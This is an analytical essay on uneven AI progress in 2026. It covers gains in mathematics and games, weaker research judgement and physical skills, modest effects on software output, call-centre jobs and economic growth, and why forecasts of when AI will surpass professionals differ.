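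Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the research literature up to 2025. Instead of using human graders, they compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions well but did much worse on concrete approaches. This is good evidence that AI does not yet choose approaches as a research community does, but weaker evidence that its ideas are bad, since a brilliant proposal that nobody pursued in 2026 would score poorly.

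### How far checkable answers explain the pattern

One explanation for all this is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, because training can then reward correct attempts without waiting for a person to judge them. This fits the "growing chasm" that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

| Work | What decides success | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Famous open problems in mathematics | A proof, often checked by computer | 32 of 100 solved in six months |
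| Unfamiliar games | The game itself | From 0.50% to 62.7% in the standard setup |
| Experiments on a given AI problem | A numerical score | The best model overtook the best human attempts |
| Freelance projects | A person comparing two pieces of work | Up to 15.8% of projects |
| Designs for political studies | Graders' preferences | Nearly all new models ahead of a leading expert |
| Choosing between research proposals | Agreement with researchers | At best 60%, where guessing gives 50% |

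The table mostly supports the explanation, but political science is an exception. No computer can check whether a study of American elections is well designed, yet models went from losing to winning within months. They may have learned general standards of good reasoning from other subjects or from recent papers. Either way, AI can advance suddenly without automatic checking, as long as people broadly agree on what counts as good.

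Another exception is that a model can do badly in a field where computers can easily check the work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested the latest models on 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, one of the easiest fields to check by computer.

Physical work is harder for the explanation to account for. It is usually obvious whether a robot has folded a shirt, yet Moravec put hand-eye coordination among the last abilities that machines would acquire. The difference is that a robot's failed attempt takes much longer than a wrong proof and may break something. Driving has one of the longest public records of any physical skill. Five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race in 2005, but Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, did not open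 a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, until 2020. Most taxis in the world still have drivers in 2026. A car that drives well 99% of the time is not reliable enough to be a taxi, although a program can attract wide attention by solving only 9% of famous open problems.

So results have to be easy to check and failures have to be tolerable. This suggests that robots will improve faster if developers can train them in realistic simulations, where mistakes do little harm, but it gives no reason to expect robotics to catch up with mathematics soon. All the tests in the table involve work on a computer, so rapid progress on them is very weak evidence of progress in physical work.

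The gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended work is closing in some places. METR has also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. But the improvement is mostly in how well AI carries out work, and there is much less evidence that it has become better at deciding which work is worth doing.

### What has changed outside the tests

The advance in mathematics has had little practical effect. In *The Mathocalypse*, written just after OpenAI's release, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. He had no doubt that some would come if mathematicians understood the new ideas well enough to apply them. People need a long time to understand 372 sets of results, so human study could delay their practical use. Aaronson notes that AI could instead do the understanding and applying as well, which would remove that delay and most of the human involvement.

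Something similar has happened in computer security. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that databases of known software flaws have grown much faster over the past year than databases of flaws that attackers have exploited. The number of serious flaws has also accelerated less than the total. The number of discoveries therefore greatly overstates the immediate change in the world. AI's discoveries may still be important, since a flaw that is repaired before attackers exploit it should never appear in the databases of exploited flaws.

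Software offers the most detailed evidence that effects shrink before they reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. If both increases applied to the same programmers, each release would now involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of that activity may have gone into better or larger releases, and some into work that never reached a user. The flat downloads give reason to doubt that users gained much, but people have limited time for new programs, and an improved program may not attract more downloads.

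He and colleagues reported a more favourable result in July 2026, in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against the suspicion that AI merely produces more bad code. But developers could have met the target partly by splitting their work into smaller changes, and the study did not measure what customers received.

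Language models are especially good at conversation, so call centres should be among the first workplaces to show a large effect. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call-centre employment worldwide had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. At that pace, about 2% a year, employment would take roughly 35 years to halve. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, which suggests that AI contributed but doesn't prove it. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. In the Philippines, however, contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to an industry association count reported by The Straits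 Times in November.

So far, the sudden improvement in AI's ability to hold a conversation has shown up in the employment figures only as a gradual decline. A steeper fall could still come. A company can stop needing workers long before it lets them go, and employers may be waiting for contracts to end or for the next model.

A break is even harder to find in figures for whole economies. World output is still growing at about its usual rate, roughly as one would expect even if the gains in software were genuine. Software is only about 2% of the American economy, so producing 30% more of it, valued at the old prices, would give national output a one-time increase of about 0.6%. That is less than four months of ordinary growth in income per person, and it could be spread over several years and hidden by changes in interest rates or trade. Ordinary growth does show, however, that AI has not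 yet taken over a large share of the world's work.

Price may keep the effects uneven even as models improve. Kan and colleagues argue that AI's impact is "nowhere near evenly distributed" and expect it to become more uneven, because the best model is already not worth its price for many tasks. A cheaper model writes a routine letter just as well. They think each new generation of models matters mainly to a few demanding fields, such as chip design, biology and AI research itself. That would hold back broad economic effects without slowing the research loop that a runaway depends on.

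### Forecasts that assume different breadth

These two kinds of unevenness help explain why AI forecasts differ by more than twenty years. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those assuming that it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) said 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, thinks AI may well beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

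The word "every" accounts for some of the difference. Suppose there are 200 such occupations, and that by a certain year AI has a 99% chance of having overtaken professionals in any one of them. If the occupations are independent, the chance that it has overtaken them in all 200 is only about 13%. If a single general ability determines the outcome in every occupation, the chance is 99%. Someone who expects each occupation to need its own data, tools and practical know-how will therefore give a much later date than someone who expects one very capable system to learn them all, even if both make the same forecast for a typical job.

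The AI Futures Project makes the second assumption more or less explicitly, since it expects automated AI research to produce systems that master everything else. "Virtually all" also allows for a few exceptions. The panel's dates do not show how its members reasoned. A date near 2050 could mean slow progress everywhere, or rapid progress in most occupations and decades of delay in a few. Only rapid progress in most occupations would transform the world long before that date.

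The panel also answered before most of the year's results in mathematics, which would probably affect its forecasts. But mathematics is only one occupation, and its results are unusually easy to check. Evidence about the slowest occupations would matter more. Agents succeeded on 15.8% of freelance projects and did not meet Epoch AI's standard for employees. This makes it harder to believe that only a few exceptions remain, though it does not show that AI needs until 2050.

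### Breaks that come close together

AI's progress in mathematics, unfamiliar games and the design of political studies fits the idea of a sudden break within a domain. Its record in research judgement, freelance work and physical skills fits the idea that progress is uneven across domains. Both ideas can be true because AI needs a different level of ability to be useful in each field. A steadily improving system can pass the level needed for a proof within months and remain well below the reliability needed to drive a taxi. Employment and growth change more slowly still, because they also depend on firms, customers and regulators.

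The breaks of 2026 still differ from Robinson's rolling frontier, where separate, specialised systems beat top human players at chess and Go nineteen years apart. Sherburn dates the acceleration in experimental design to December 2025. Models began to surpass Snyder's study designs in January 2026, the wave in mathematics began around the middle of the year, and the score on ARC-AGI-3 had jumped by September. General-purpose language models produced much of this progress, and a single improvement to such a model can make it good enough in several fields at about the same time.

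Some of the clustering may come from what people choose to measure and publish, since a test that shows a dramatic change attracts more attention. But the clustering still weakens the argument that automation must reach one field after another because it depends on a long series of separate inventions. If later breaks also come in clusters, the economy could grow modestly for years before several occupations change together. How many change at once would depend on how many other obstacles remain in each. In 2026, the most important obstacles are still the difficulty of choosing worthwhile problems, working reliably without supervision and handling physical objects.
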